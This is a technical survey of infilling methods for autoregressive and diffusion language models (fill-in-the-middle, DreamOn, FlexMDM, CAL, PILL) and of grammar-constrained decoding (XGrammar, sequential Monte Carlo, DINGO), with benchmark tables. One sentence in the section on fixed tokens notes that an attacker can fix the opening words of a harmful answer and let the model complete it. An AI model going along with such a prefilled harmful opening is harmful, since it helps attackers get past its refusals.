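Autoregressive models can learn infilling from rearranged training data. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut documents into three pieces at random and moved the middle piece to the end. Each rearranged document therefore contains the prefix, the suffix and then the middle, with a special marker token before each piece. To fill a gap, a program supplies the prefix and suffix followed by the marker for the middle. The model then generates text from left to right until it produces an end-of-text token, which signals that the middle joins the suffix. The program then puts the pieces back in order.

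Rearranging documents does almost no harm to a model's ordinary left-to-right writing if done during the original training. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranging half the documents. The two versions were equally good at left-to-right writing, for both code and natural language. In further runs, rearranging up to 90 per cent of the documents also did no harm, and it improved infilling. Their explanation is that a rearranged document amounts to three shorter documents, each of which the model still learns to predict from left to right.

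Teaching a model to infill after pretraining takes a lot of extra training. In one experiment, a model trained on 100 billion tokens without rearrangement was fine-tuned in 16 different ways. Only one run caught up with a model that had seen rearranged documents from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens.

The training gaps should also resemble the gaps users leave. On tasks in which the gap could start or end anywhere, even inside a word, a model trained on gaps of whole lines solved 1.5 per cent, while one trained on gaps cut between arbitrary characters solved 32 per cent. Masked diffusion models train on whole tokens, so they would probably have similar trouble with a gap that starts inside a word.

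The typical failure is a middle that never connects to the suffix. In one of Bavarian and colleagues' examples, the text opens with a childhood spent on video games and closes with an interest in AI research. One generated middle kept describing the games until it reached the length limit and broke off mid-sentence. When no suffix follows, a program can trim such a text back to its last complete sentence, but a trimmed middle would still not connect to the suffix. A missing end-of-text token is a sign of this failure, so a program can generate several middles and prefer those that end with the token.

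Fill-in-the-middle training is now standard for code models, including StarCoder, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder.

### An advantage that did not show in the results

The usual test is HumanEval-Infilling. It removes lines from the reference solutions to 164 Python problems, asks the model to restore them, and runs the completed program against unit tests. There are 1,033 tasks with a single missing line and 5,815 with a missing stretch of one or more lines. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamOn*, compared both kinds of model in February 2026. They gave the ordinary diffusion models a fixed gap of 64 masks. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt:

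| | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| *Autoregressive, with fill-in-the-middle training* | | |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73.0 | 45.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 89.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.6 | 58.7 |
| *Diffusion, 64 masks* | | |
| LLaDA-8B | 48.3 | 21.1 |
| DreamCoder-7B | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| *Diffusion, adjustable length* | | |
| DreamCoder-7B with DreamOn | 92.1 | 63.8 |

The models that supposedly suit infilling by nature were far behind those that had to learn it as a trick. The cause is the length of the gap. A masked diffusion model always fills exactly as many positions as it is given, so it samples from p(middle | prefix, suffix, length). Someone else has to supply the length, and a user who leaves a gap doesn't know how many tokens belong there. Wu and colleagues varied the number of masks:

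| Masks at the start | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | True length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line, DreamCoder-7B | 24.9 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 55.5 | 93.3 |
| Single-line, with DreamOn | 88.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| Multi-line, DreamCoder-7B | 5.5 | 14.7 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 69.0 |
| Multi-line, with DreamOn | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 66.6 |

When DreamCoder gets as many masks as the reference solution has tokens, its single-line score rises to 93.3, so it can already write the missing code. Comparing this with Qwen's 92.6 is not quite fair, because the true length is a hint about the answer that Qwen did not receive. However, using 64 masks understates how well the ordinary diffusion models can do on single lines, since 16 masks gave 72.6. But no fixed number comes close to the true length, because the missing lines differ in length.

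*Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (Liu, Yang and Su, 2026) shows how the wrong number of masks affects LLaDA's output on a task whose correct answer has ten tokens. With four masks, LLaDA wrote a truncated line, and with 16, it padded the line with extra code that could divide by zero. In a chat answer, a diffusion model can fill leftover positions with end-of-text tokens, but its training doesn't teach it to do so before a suffix.

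### Models that change the length as they write

DreamOn trains an existing diffusion model to predict two additional tokens, "expand" and "delete". The sampler replaces a predicted "expand" with two masks and removes any position where the model predicts "delete". Suppose the gap in "It opens ▢ ▢ morning" should hold "at nine every". The model might fill the first mask with "at" and predict "expand" for the second, which leaves two masks for "nine" and "every". If there were five masks, it could fill three and predict "delete" for the fourth. The sampler also removes any masks to the right of a deleted position, which reduced the average number of steps for a multi-line gap that started with 64 masks from 123 to 52.

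For training, Wu and colleagues split about 110,000 Python solutions into prefix, middle and suffix. They merged some runs of tokens in the middle into a single "expand" token and appended up to 64 "delete" tokens. Fine-tuning took about five hours on eight H800 GPUs, or 0.15 per cent of the computation needed to train a base model. Without "delete", the single-line score fell to 37.8 when infilling started with 64 masks. Without "expand", the score fell to 25.1 when it started with four.

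When both versions receive the true length, the fine-tuned model does slightly worse than the original, so the gain comes from length control rather than from extra training on Python. The starting length still matters for longer gaps. DreamOn's multi-line score beats Qwen's only when the gap starts with 32 or 64 masks. The diffusion model that finally matched the autoregressive ones had, like them, been specially trained on texts with the middle removed. DreamOn's developers have so far tested it only on code.

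Insertion models don't need a starting length at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion*, introduced FlexMDM, which can begin with an empty text and alternates between inserting masks and filling them. Besides the usual token probabilities, its network predicts how many tokens are still missing between each pair of neighbours. If time runs from 0 to 1, the average number of masks to insert at one place in a step of size h is

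h · (expected number still missing) / (1 − t)

Halfway through sampling, with steps of 0.1 and four tokens expected to be missing, the sampler draws the number of masks to insert at random, with an average of 0.8. Kim and colleagues prove that with perfect predictions the method samples from the true distribution of texts, regardless of the order in which it fills the masks.

The benefit is largest when a text has several gaps. Kim and colleagues trained small models to find a path through a maze that visits a given list of checkpoints. An ordinary masked model must fix each checkpoint's position in the sequence in advance, which requires a guess at the length of every stretch between them. FlexMDM starts with only the list and inserts steps where needed. At the easiest level, with two checkpoints, FlexMDM succeeded in 92 per cent of cases and the masked model in 68 per cent. With 12 checkpoints,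 the rates were 90 and 24 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also converted LLaDA-8B into a FlexMDM, which took three days on 16 H100 GPUs, and then instruction-trained it. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on single-line infilling, compared with 52 per cent for a LLaDA given the same instruction training. Liu and colleagues measured 87.6 per cent for the unconverted LLaDA when it was given the true length, so the converted model probably still gets many lengths wrong, although the two test set-ups differ.

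*Edit Flows* (2025), by Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, allows the model to insert, delete and replace tokens at any point. *Edit-Based Flow Matching for Temporal Point Processes* (2025) explains that, for training, a program pads the noisy and clean texts with blanks to the same length and compares them position by position. The model should insert a word that appears only in the clean text, delete one that appears only in the noisy text, and make a replacement where the two words differ. The network must therefore predict which word to insert as well as where. FlexMDM avoids this additional work by inserting only masks. Peng and colleagues collected results on ordinary HumanEval problems, which ask for a whole function and so don't measure infilling. At 1.3 billion parameters, Edit Flows solved 12.8 per cent of them at the first attempt, compared with 9.1 per cent for a masked model of the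 same size.

The insertion model in *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) can fill several gaps at once, but it adds only one token per gap in each step, which makes it harder to exploit the links between neighbouring words. The paper leaves larger models and longer texts to future work. Insertion is harder in continuous models because a new element can take any value instead of one from a fixed vocabulary. *Branching Flows* (2025) avoids this problem by splitting existing elements in two rather than inserting new ones.

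### Estimating the length before writing

DreamOn and FlexMDM fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, so they are not strictly inference-time control. Two methods from 2026 leave the weights unchanged and choose a length before generation starts.

The first, by Liu and colleagues, reads the length from the model's own confidence. It inserts L masks, runs the network once, and averages the probability of the top token over all L positions. This average tends to peak when L is close to the true length. However, it also falls as L grows, because the middle of a long gap is far from any context. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the average confidence at wrong lengths on 100 tasks, which they left out of the tests, and fitted a curve:

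B(L) = 1.00 · e^(−1.77L) + 0.56 · e^(−0.06L) + 0.24

CAL chooses the length L with the highest ratio of measured confidence to B(L). Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.65 with four masks and 0.60 with ten, while B is 0.68 for four and 0.55 for ten. The ratios are then about 0.96 and 1.09, so CAL chooses ten masks even though raw confidence is higher with four.

Trying every length would be slow, so CAL starts from a guess and tries neighbouring lengths in both directions until the ratio stops improving. This takes 11 to 18 extra runs of the network. The search often gets stuck near a bad guess. For LLaDA on single lines, CAL reached 73.6 per cent when it started at eight masks and 52.6 per cent when it started at 32. The curve was fitted on one model and only on code, but it also worked for other models and for ordinary prose, with smaller gains in prose. A missing phrase in a story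 can be short or long and still make sense, so the model's confidence has no sharp peak.

*Predict, Don't Iterate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes PILL, a method that predicts the length of the missing text instead of searching for it. PILL puts a single mask between prefix and suffix and runs the diffusion model once. A small separate network, called a probe, estimates the length from the model's internal values at the mask and the tokens around it. On single-line tasks, the estimate was off by an average of 2.5 tokens. Since even a small error can ruin the code, PILL generates five candidates, with lengths from two tokens below the estimate to two tokens above it.

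All five candidates share one run of the network per step. They sit side by side in the input, and each can attend to the prefix and suffix but not to the other candidates. The model also infers the length of a gap from the position numbers. Xu and colleagues gave LLaDA a sentence in which 13 books and 23 books make "▢ books", where the answer "36" takes two tokens. With one mask and one skipped position number, LLaDA output only "3" or only "6", depending on which side of the mask the skipped number was. PILL therefore widens or narrows the spacing between position numbers so that every candidate spans the same distance.

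One more run chooses among the candidates using a score that gives equal weight to two terms. The first is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the prefix, and the second is the average log-probability of a few suffix tokens given the prefix and the candidate. These terms correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule at the start of this section. On LLaDA's single-line tasks, using both terms solved 71.4 per cent, the first alone 69.0 per cent and the second alone 64.0 per cent. A perfect choice among the same candidates would have solved 81.9 per cent, so about ten points are lost in the selection.

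The methods differ widely in the amount of computation they need. In the table below, the single-line scores for DreamOn and CAL are averages over several starting lengths. The scores without a method in the DreamOn, CAL and PILL rows are also averaged this way. The true-length score for LLaDA comes from Liu and colleagues.

| | Preparation | Extra work for each gap | Without the method | With it | True length |
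|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamOn (DreamCoder-7B) | 5 hours on 8 H800 GPUs | steps that add or remove masks | 55.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| FlexMDM (LLaDA-8B) | 3 days on 16 H100 GPUs, then instruction training | steps that insert masks | 52 | 65 | – |
| CAL (LLaDA-8B) | fitting a curve to 100 tasks | 11–18 network runs | 44.8 | 65.5 | 87.6 |
| PILL (LLaDA-8B) | 100 minutes on one A40 GPU | 2 network runs, larger input | 44.7 | 71.4 | 87.6 |

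PILL took 1.18 seconds per task, compared with 1.10 for the plain model and 2.13 for CAL. The plain model's time is an average over four gap lengths, some of them too long. PILL took 22 per cent longer than a single generation at the length it predicts. Its lead over CAL also depends on the best starting length for the search being unknown. When CAL started from the best length for each test set, it beat PILL on two of six code benchmarks, including the single-line one, where it scored 73.5 to PILL's 71.4.

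Fine-tuning still seems to work better for code. DreamOn closes more than 90% of the gap to the true-length score, PILL about 60% and CAL about half. Xu and colleagues compared PILL with DreamOn only on ordinary prose, where PILL matched the missing words slightly better, even with a probe trained only on code. They warn that fine-tuning for length control may weaken a model's general abilities, but neither paper reports a test of this. A developer who needs a code editor would do better to fine-tune, while PILL suits someone who wants to keep a general model unchanged.

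PILL also handles several gaps at once. On Python programs with more than one gap, it raised the success rate from 33.8 to 45.6 per cent and took only 1.5 per cent longer than the plain model. CAL reached 40.7 per cent but took 2.6 times as long as PILL. Fill-in-the-middle training, as Bavarian and colleagues describe it, covers only one gap per document, so denoising should have its clearest advantage on texts with several gaps, but none of these comparisons included an autoregressive model.

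### Suffixes outside the block, and guidance

The models in these tests read the whole text at once, which gives them a natural advantage in infilling. Block diffusion models lose most of this advantage because they read only the finished blocks and the current one, and so cannot use a suffix that belongs in a later block. DiffusionGemma could in principle keep a suffix fixed if the gap and the suffix both fit into one 256-token canvas. Nemotron's 16-token blocks have room for little more than the gap. If the gap and suffix don't fit into one block, the program has to place the suffix before the gap, as in fill-in-the-middle prompting, and the model must have learned to handle that order.

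Uniform-state noise may cause another problem even within a block. Unlike a masked model, a uniform-state model has learned to treat every visible token as possibly corrupted. Unless the network also receives a signal that marks the suffix as fixed, it will probably give the suffix too little weight, even though the sampler restores it after every step.

Guidance also needs adapting before it can help fill gaps. For ordinary code completion, Peng and colleagues guide PlaidQ by comparing its prediction under the full prompt with its prediction under a weakened prompt, which keeps the first 16 tokens and replaces the rest with noise. With the same number of denoising steps, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts by 11 to 12 percentage points in the runs with reported figures. They did not use guidance for infilling because they had defined the weakened prompt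 only for a single clean prefix, and a gap has clean text on both sides. Without guidance, PlaidQ solved 37.9 per cent of single-line infilling tasks, compared with 32.5 per cent for Open-dCoder, a discrete diffusion model of similar size.

The guidance formula could also be applied to infilling. A masked model can make the prediction without the condition by hiding either the suffix alone or the text on both sides of the gap. Hiding only the suffix would amplify its influence, which might help the middle join up with it. Hiding both sides would push the model to follow all of the context more closely. Peng and colleagues tested neither option.

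### What fixed tokens guarantee

Fixed tokens always appear in the output, because the sampler either never changes them or restores them after every step. This makes infilling a simple way to meet a hard constraint such as "the letter must end with this sentence". Fill-in-the-middle generation with an autoregressive model gives the same guarantee, because the program pastes the original suffix back word for word after the generated text.

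Neither method guarantees that the new text agrees with the fixed text. If an invoice must end with "Total: 40 euros" and the model fills in the items and their prices, nothing forces the prices to add up to 40. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, DreamCoder received the true length and the surrounding code stayed intact, but the finished program failed its tests in 7 per cent of single-line tasks and 31 per cent of multi-line tasks. An autoregressive model that can't reach the suffix often fails to stop, which makes the problem visible. A diffusion model with a fixed number of masks always finishes exactly at the suffix, so this sign of a bad join is missing.

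The fixed text can also be wrong. If the line after the gap contains a bug, the model cannot edit that line and can only try to compensate for it in the gap. A template with fixed brackets and field names does not ensure valid JSON, because one stray quotation mark in a gap breaks the file. Preventing this requires a sampler that checks the grammar across all the gaps. Fixed tokens are also a safety weakness, because an attacker can fix the opening words of a harmful answer and let the model fill in the rest.

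## Hard format rules under left-to-right decoding

A program can make an autoregressive model write valid JSON by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero before the model chooses each token, then rescaling the rest to add up to 1. This method, called locally constrained decoding, doesn't change the model's weights and works with any way of choosing tokens. It needs the full next-token distribution, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, so users of a commercial model can use it only if the provider builds it in.

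### Computing the mask

A finite automaton can check simple rules. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, and again after "1", the mask blocks only "A". After ".2", it also blocks "." and ".2", because the number already has a decimal point. The automaton's current state records whether a decimal point has appeared, so the program doesn't have to reread the text.

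Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and checking every token at each step is slow. Outlines, the software library that Willard and Louf introduced, instead runs every token through the automaton from every state before generation and stores the tokens that fit each state. During generation, it looks up the mask for the current state.

Finite automata can't handle JSON in general, because JSON lists can be nested to any depth and a fixed number of states can't keep count of the open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting, and a pushdown automaton can check it by using a stack to record every structure still open. The stack can take infinitely many forms, so no program can compute all the masks in advance.

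Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the full stack rarely matters. Suppose the model is in the middle of a quoted string. Whether it may add the letter "k" depends only on its position within the string, but it may add a token that closes the string and then a list only if the string is inside a list. XGrammar computes in advance whether tokens like "k" are allowed, and checks the stack only for tokens that close a structure and continue beyond it. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed the stack, and a further check of what can follow each rule reduced this to 120.

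Constrained decoding is in routine use. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenAI API among the services that use it. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that call software tools. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, and from then on the mask enforces the format of that tool's inputs. In the paper's tests on tool calls, the results came within 6 per cent of unconstrained generation. Li, Dong and colleagues have built XGrammar-2 into vLLM and SGLang, although SGLang rejects JSON schemas when it runs DiffusionGemma.

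The mask allows a token only if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. The model can therefore always either add a valid token or stop with a complete output. This guarantee covers only the format, so the answer can still be wrong. Willard and Louf asked a small GPT-2 model for Noam Chomsky's year of birth and forced the answer to be "19" followed by two digits. It wrote 1952, which fits the pattern, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

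### How masking distorts the distribution

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write it. Suppose a form accepts only "New York" and "Boston", but the customer probably lives in Newcastle. Suppose also that the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Boston" 0.1, and that after "New" it gives "castle" 0.99 and "York" 0.01.

| | "New York" | "Boston" |
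|---|---|---|
| Probability without the rule | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| True conditioning on the rule | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Local masking | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Both "New" and "Boston" can begin a valid answer, so the mask allows both, and the model samples "New" nine times out of ten. The mask then blocks "castle", so the model must output "York". If the model instead generated answers without the mask and a program discarded the invalid ones, 92 per cent of the remaining answers would be "Boston".

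To get the true distribution, the sampler would have to draw token y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · Φ(y)

Here Φ(y) is the probability that the model, writing freely after y, would end with a valid output. In the example, it is 0.01 for "New" and 1 for "Boston". It is the value function from the discussion of resampling, with a score that only distinguishes valid from invalid outputs. Local masking sets Φ to 1 for every token it lets through. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, show that this is exact only if Φ is the same for all of those tokens. They also prove that, even for a language model that ignores context, computing Φ exactly for general context-free grammars is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

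They measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, so the masked and true distributions hardly overlap. This case is extreme because only about one in ten million of the model's unconstrained attempts was valid. Speculative decoding, a common way to save time by drafting several tokens ahead, does not reduce the distortion because it reproduces the masked distribution exactly.

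Masking can also spoil ordinary prose. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

### Reweighting several candidates

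Masking also gives the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on forbidden tokens. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiply each candidate's weight by this total at every step, then resample. In the example, the total is 1 at the first token and 0.01 after "New", so "New York" ends with a weight of 0.01 and "Boston" with a weight of 1.

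With unlimited candidates, these weights give exactly the true probabilities, 8 per cent for "New York" and 92 per cent for "Boston". With ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that every candidate starts with "New", in which case no reweighting can produce "Boston". Overall, the procedure with ten candidates returns "New York" 39 per cent of the time, which is much better than 90 per cent but still far from the correct 8.

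Loula and colleagues add a second set of checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. For SQL database queries, the check verifies that each column belongs to the table in question. For Python, the check runs the unfinished code on a test case and looks for errors. The table shows results with ten candidates. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 for drug-likeness. The Python experiment used no grammar because the model already wrote valid Python.

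| | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Local masking | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Masking, reweighted | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
| Masking, reweighted, with slow checks | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| The same, with resampling | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Correcting the bias alone added about four points for molecules and SQL and none for planning goals. Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and resampling. The checks test whether the output makes sense as well as whether it parses, so a developer who can write one will often gain more from it than from a more faithful distribution. They rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

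Some rules exist only as a program that accepts or rejects a text, with no grammar from which to precompute a mask. For these rules, Lipkin and colleagues use a sampler that draws a token from the unmasked distribution and tests only that token instead of the whole vocabulary. If the token breaks the rule, the sampler removes it and draws again. The accepted token has the same distribution as under full masking, but the sampler typically needs only two or three tests. On a pattern-matching task, the sampler took 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91.

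Without the full mask, the total probability of the allowed tokens is unknown. The sampler estimates it by continuing to draw until it accepts a second token:

estimated total = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. The estimate is right on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo. With five candidates, this correction raised accuracy from 57 to 61 per cent on SQL and from 18 to 53 per cent on planning goals. The share of valid JSON documents rose from 78 to 90 per cent. Local checking alone fell well short of 100 per cent partly because the checker could detect only some violations before the document was complete. Masking guarantees valid output only if the checker detects every dead end.

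### Revising or retrying one output

Markov chain Monte Carlo corrects the bias by revising one valid text repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start with a masked output, cut it at a random point and regenerate the rest under the mask. The new text w′ replaces the old text w with probability

min(1, [P(w′) · q(w | w′)] / [P(w) · q(w′ | w)])

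P is the model's own probability for a text, and q is the probability of proposing one text from the other. In the city example, suppose the sampler always restarts from the first token. A proposed "Boston" always replaces "New York", while a proposed "New York" replaces "Boston" only 1 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, the chance of "New York" falls from 90 to 34 per cent, slightly better than with ten reweighted candidates. Every intermediate text is valid, so the user can stop at any time.

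Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many varied inputs to find bugs. The inputs must be valid and differ from one another, so a distorted distribution is especially harmful. For SQLite, a widely used database program, only 2 of 500 test files generated without constraints followed the required grammar. The fuzzer reached 28.3 per cent of SQLite's branches with files from local masking and 33.7 per cent with files from the best Markov chain variant. Among the chain variants, however, those closer to the true distribution reached slightly fewer branches, so coverage doesn't depend only on fidelity to the model.

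In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) reduce the waste in the exact method of discarding invalid outputs. Their program records every forbidden next token along the path the model took in each attempt, and subtracts the probability of those tokens from all later draws. If the first attempt at the city is "Newcastle", the program removes that answer and lowers the probability of "New" from 0.9 to 0.08. From then on, every draw is valid and follows the true distribution exactly.

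They compared the methods on 1,034 SQL questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Correct queries | Generations per query |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Retrying until valid | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Retrying, with dead ends removed | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rejection | 56.7% | 10 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 56.9% | 10 |

The margins of error are about one point, so the four corrected methods perform about equally, and all of them beat masking. Simple retrying works well for SQL because the model writes valid SQL about half the time. On XML files with a demanding grammar, simple retrying failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts, while the version that removes dead ends produced them in 440.

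### Looking ahead

Another approach is to estimate Φ before choosing the token, so that a single output comes closer to the true distribution. One estimate that needs little compute is the total probability of the tokens that would be valid immediately after the candidate token. In one of the bracket tests by Nie, Meng and colleagues, this estimate reduced the total variation distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, while exact calculation, which is possible for small languages, reduced it to 0.014. The estimate also made results worse for some JSON formats.

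Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate Φ. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and label each by whether it parses. The small model learns to predict this label from the parser's current state, the partly written word and the candidate next token. During generation, the sampler multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. Averaged over their grammars, the KL divergence between the output distribution and the true one was four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction depends on grammar rather than meaning, so two texts in the same grammatical state get the same correction even if the language model would continue them differently.

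None of these corrections ensures that the output finishes within the token limit. A model can keep opening JSON brackets, each of them valid, until it reaches the limit with all of them still open. Dang and colleagues prevent this with globally constrained decoding, which allows a token only if a valid ending still fits in the tokens that remain after it. If two brackets are open and three tokens remain, a third opening bracket would leave two tokens to close three brackets, so the mask blocks it.

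To compute this mask, the program works backwards from the last position. It marks the automaton states that count as a valid ending, then the states that can reach one of them in one token, in two tokens, and so on. After t tokens of a budget of n, the mask allows only tokens that lead to a state from which a valid ending can be reached in n − t − 1 more tokens. Shorter outputs are also allowed, because the program pads them to the full length. Dang and colleagues tested the method on function calls with a budget of 128 tokens. With 16 candidates, local masking produced valid JSON 95.4 per cent of the time, and the global mask did so 100 per cent of the time. Generation took 1.08 times as long with local masking as with no constraint, and 1.10 times as long with the global mask.

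The global mask still treats a barely possible ending like a likely one. For this reason, Dang and colleagues also offer a version with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which a program can sum over all valid continuations exactly. They train it to imitate the language model, then combine the two models' predictions for each token and correct the remaining error with sequential Monte Carlo. On SQL questions, it helped only with several candidates:

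| Correct queries | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Global mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, and with eight candidates it was hardly better than the global mask alone. The global mask is the better choice for most developers, but it requires the rule to be expressed as a finite automaton, which can become large. The automaton for SQL had about 32,000 states.

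### Rules about the distant future

When a program can recognise dead ends, left-to-right decoding can easily produce valid output, but sampling that output from the right distribution is hard. The difficulty depends largely on how far ahead the rule reaches. In the city example, the mistake shows up one token after the model makes it. A rule that a sentence must contain the word "snow" blocks nothing until the model tries to stop, because the word could always come later. Local masking then prevents the model from stopping until "snow" appears, while a global mask forces the word in just before the token limit. Both methods satisfy the rule but may put the word where it doesn't belong.

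Resampling can't detect this early because the total probability of the allowed tokens stays close to 1 until the end, when all the candidates may already have gone wrong. Retrying has a similar weakness, which Parys and colleagues illustrate with a rule that requires a particular token at position 20. Each failed attempt rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings, so it barely helps later attempts. In one of their SQLite tests, which required two test blocks in each file, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

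A good estimate of Φ would solve the problem, but estimating Φ requires predicting what the model will write many tokens later, and Zhu and Lu's bound shows that errors in these predictions can have severe effects in long texts. A rule that fixes the exact words at the end is easier to satisfy, because a model trained to fill in the middle can be given those words before it generates the text that precedes them.

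## Hard format rules under parallel denoising

Autoregressive models can enforce a format rule by blocking invalid next tokens, because all the earlier tokens are final. A diffusion model with factorized predictions samples the tokens in each step independently, so tokens that are each valid on their own can still break the rule together.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) illustrates this with decimal numbers. Suppose an output must contain one "1" and one dot, so only "1." and ".1" are valid. With invented numbers, the model gives the dot a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.7 at the second, and gives "1" the rest. A filter that checks each position separately allows the dot at both, because a dot is valid in either place. The sampler then picks the most likely character at each position and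 outputs "..", which isn't a number.

The sampler could instead settle the characters from left to right and block a second dot once it has placed the first. This prevents "..", but it favours the wrong answer:

| | "1." | ".1" | ".." | "11" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Blocking from left to right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricting the joint distribution | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

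The bottom row keeps the two valid combinations, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and divides each by their sum. Blocking from left to right picks the first character without using the fact that a dot fits better in second place.

In *DINGO*, Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does in practice. They asked Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model initialised from an autoregressive one, for JSON that fits a given schema. The instruction-trained version succeeded 85 per cent of the time without constraints and only 30 per cent with left-to-right blocking. One reason is that blocking ensures only a valid beginning, and the model may use up its 128 tokens before completing the JSON. Blocking did help models without instruction training, which wrote much less valid JSON to begin with. LLaDA's base version, for example, rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

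### Choosing whole texts with an automaton

DINGO finds the likeliest valid text without trying every combination. It goes through the positions in order and keeps, for each state of a finite automaton, only the most probable text that leads there. For the number example, the state records how many dots have appeared:

| | No dot | One dot | Two dots (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After position 1 | "1" (0.40) | "." (0.60) | – |
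| After position 2 | "11" (0.12) | "1." (0.28) | ".." (0.42) |

Both "1." and ".1" lead to the state "one dot". DINGO drops ".1" because its probability is only 0.18 and no later token could make up the difference. In general, the best probability for state q after position i is

W(i, q) = max over q′ of W(i − 1, q′) · V(q′, q)

Here V(q′, q) is the probability of the most likely token at position i that moves the automaton from q′ to q. If the sampler leaves a position masked in this step, DINGO allows a move to any state that a single token could reach from the current one. At the end, DINGO picks the most probable text that finishes in a state from which a valid output is still possible.

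With DINGO, all four models in the JSON test scored 100 per cent, and generation took at most 3 per cent longer. But the test counts any answer that fits the schema as correct, so this score shows little beyond the guarantee. Word problems that ask for a formula are more informative because the formula also has to be right. LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved 19 per cent of them without a constraint, 27 per cent with left-to-right blocking and 32 per cent with DINGO.

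DINGO returns the same text whenever the model makes the same predictions, which is a drawback for anyone who wants varied outputs. Dang and Ermon therefore sample from the valid texts in proportion to their probabilities, using two passes over the positions.

The backward pass starts at the last position and computes, for every state, the total probability β of all valid endings. In the example, β after the first character is 0.7 if no dot has appeared, because the second character must then be a dot, and 0.3 if one has. The forward pass then draws the tokens from left to right, each with a probability proportional to

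p(token) · β(state after the token)

For the first character, this gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for "1" and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the dot, or 61 and 39 per cent after rescaling. These are the exact values for the joint distribution.

β has the same role as Φ in left-to-right decoding, the probability that the rest of the text will turn out valid. Φ is hard to compute for an autoregressive model because every token changes the predictions for all later ones. Within one denoising step the predictions are fixed, so a program can add up the valid endings position by position. The factorized prediction causes the invalid combinations, but it also makes an exact correction affordable.

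The sampler draws a complete valid text in each step and commits only some of its tokens. At least one valid text therefore contains all the committed tokens, so the final output is always valid.

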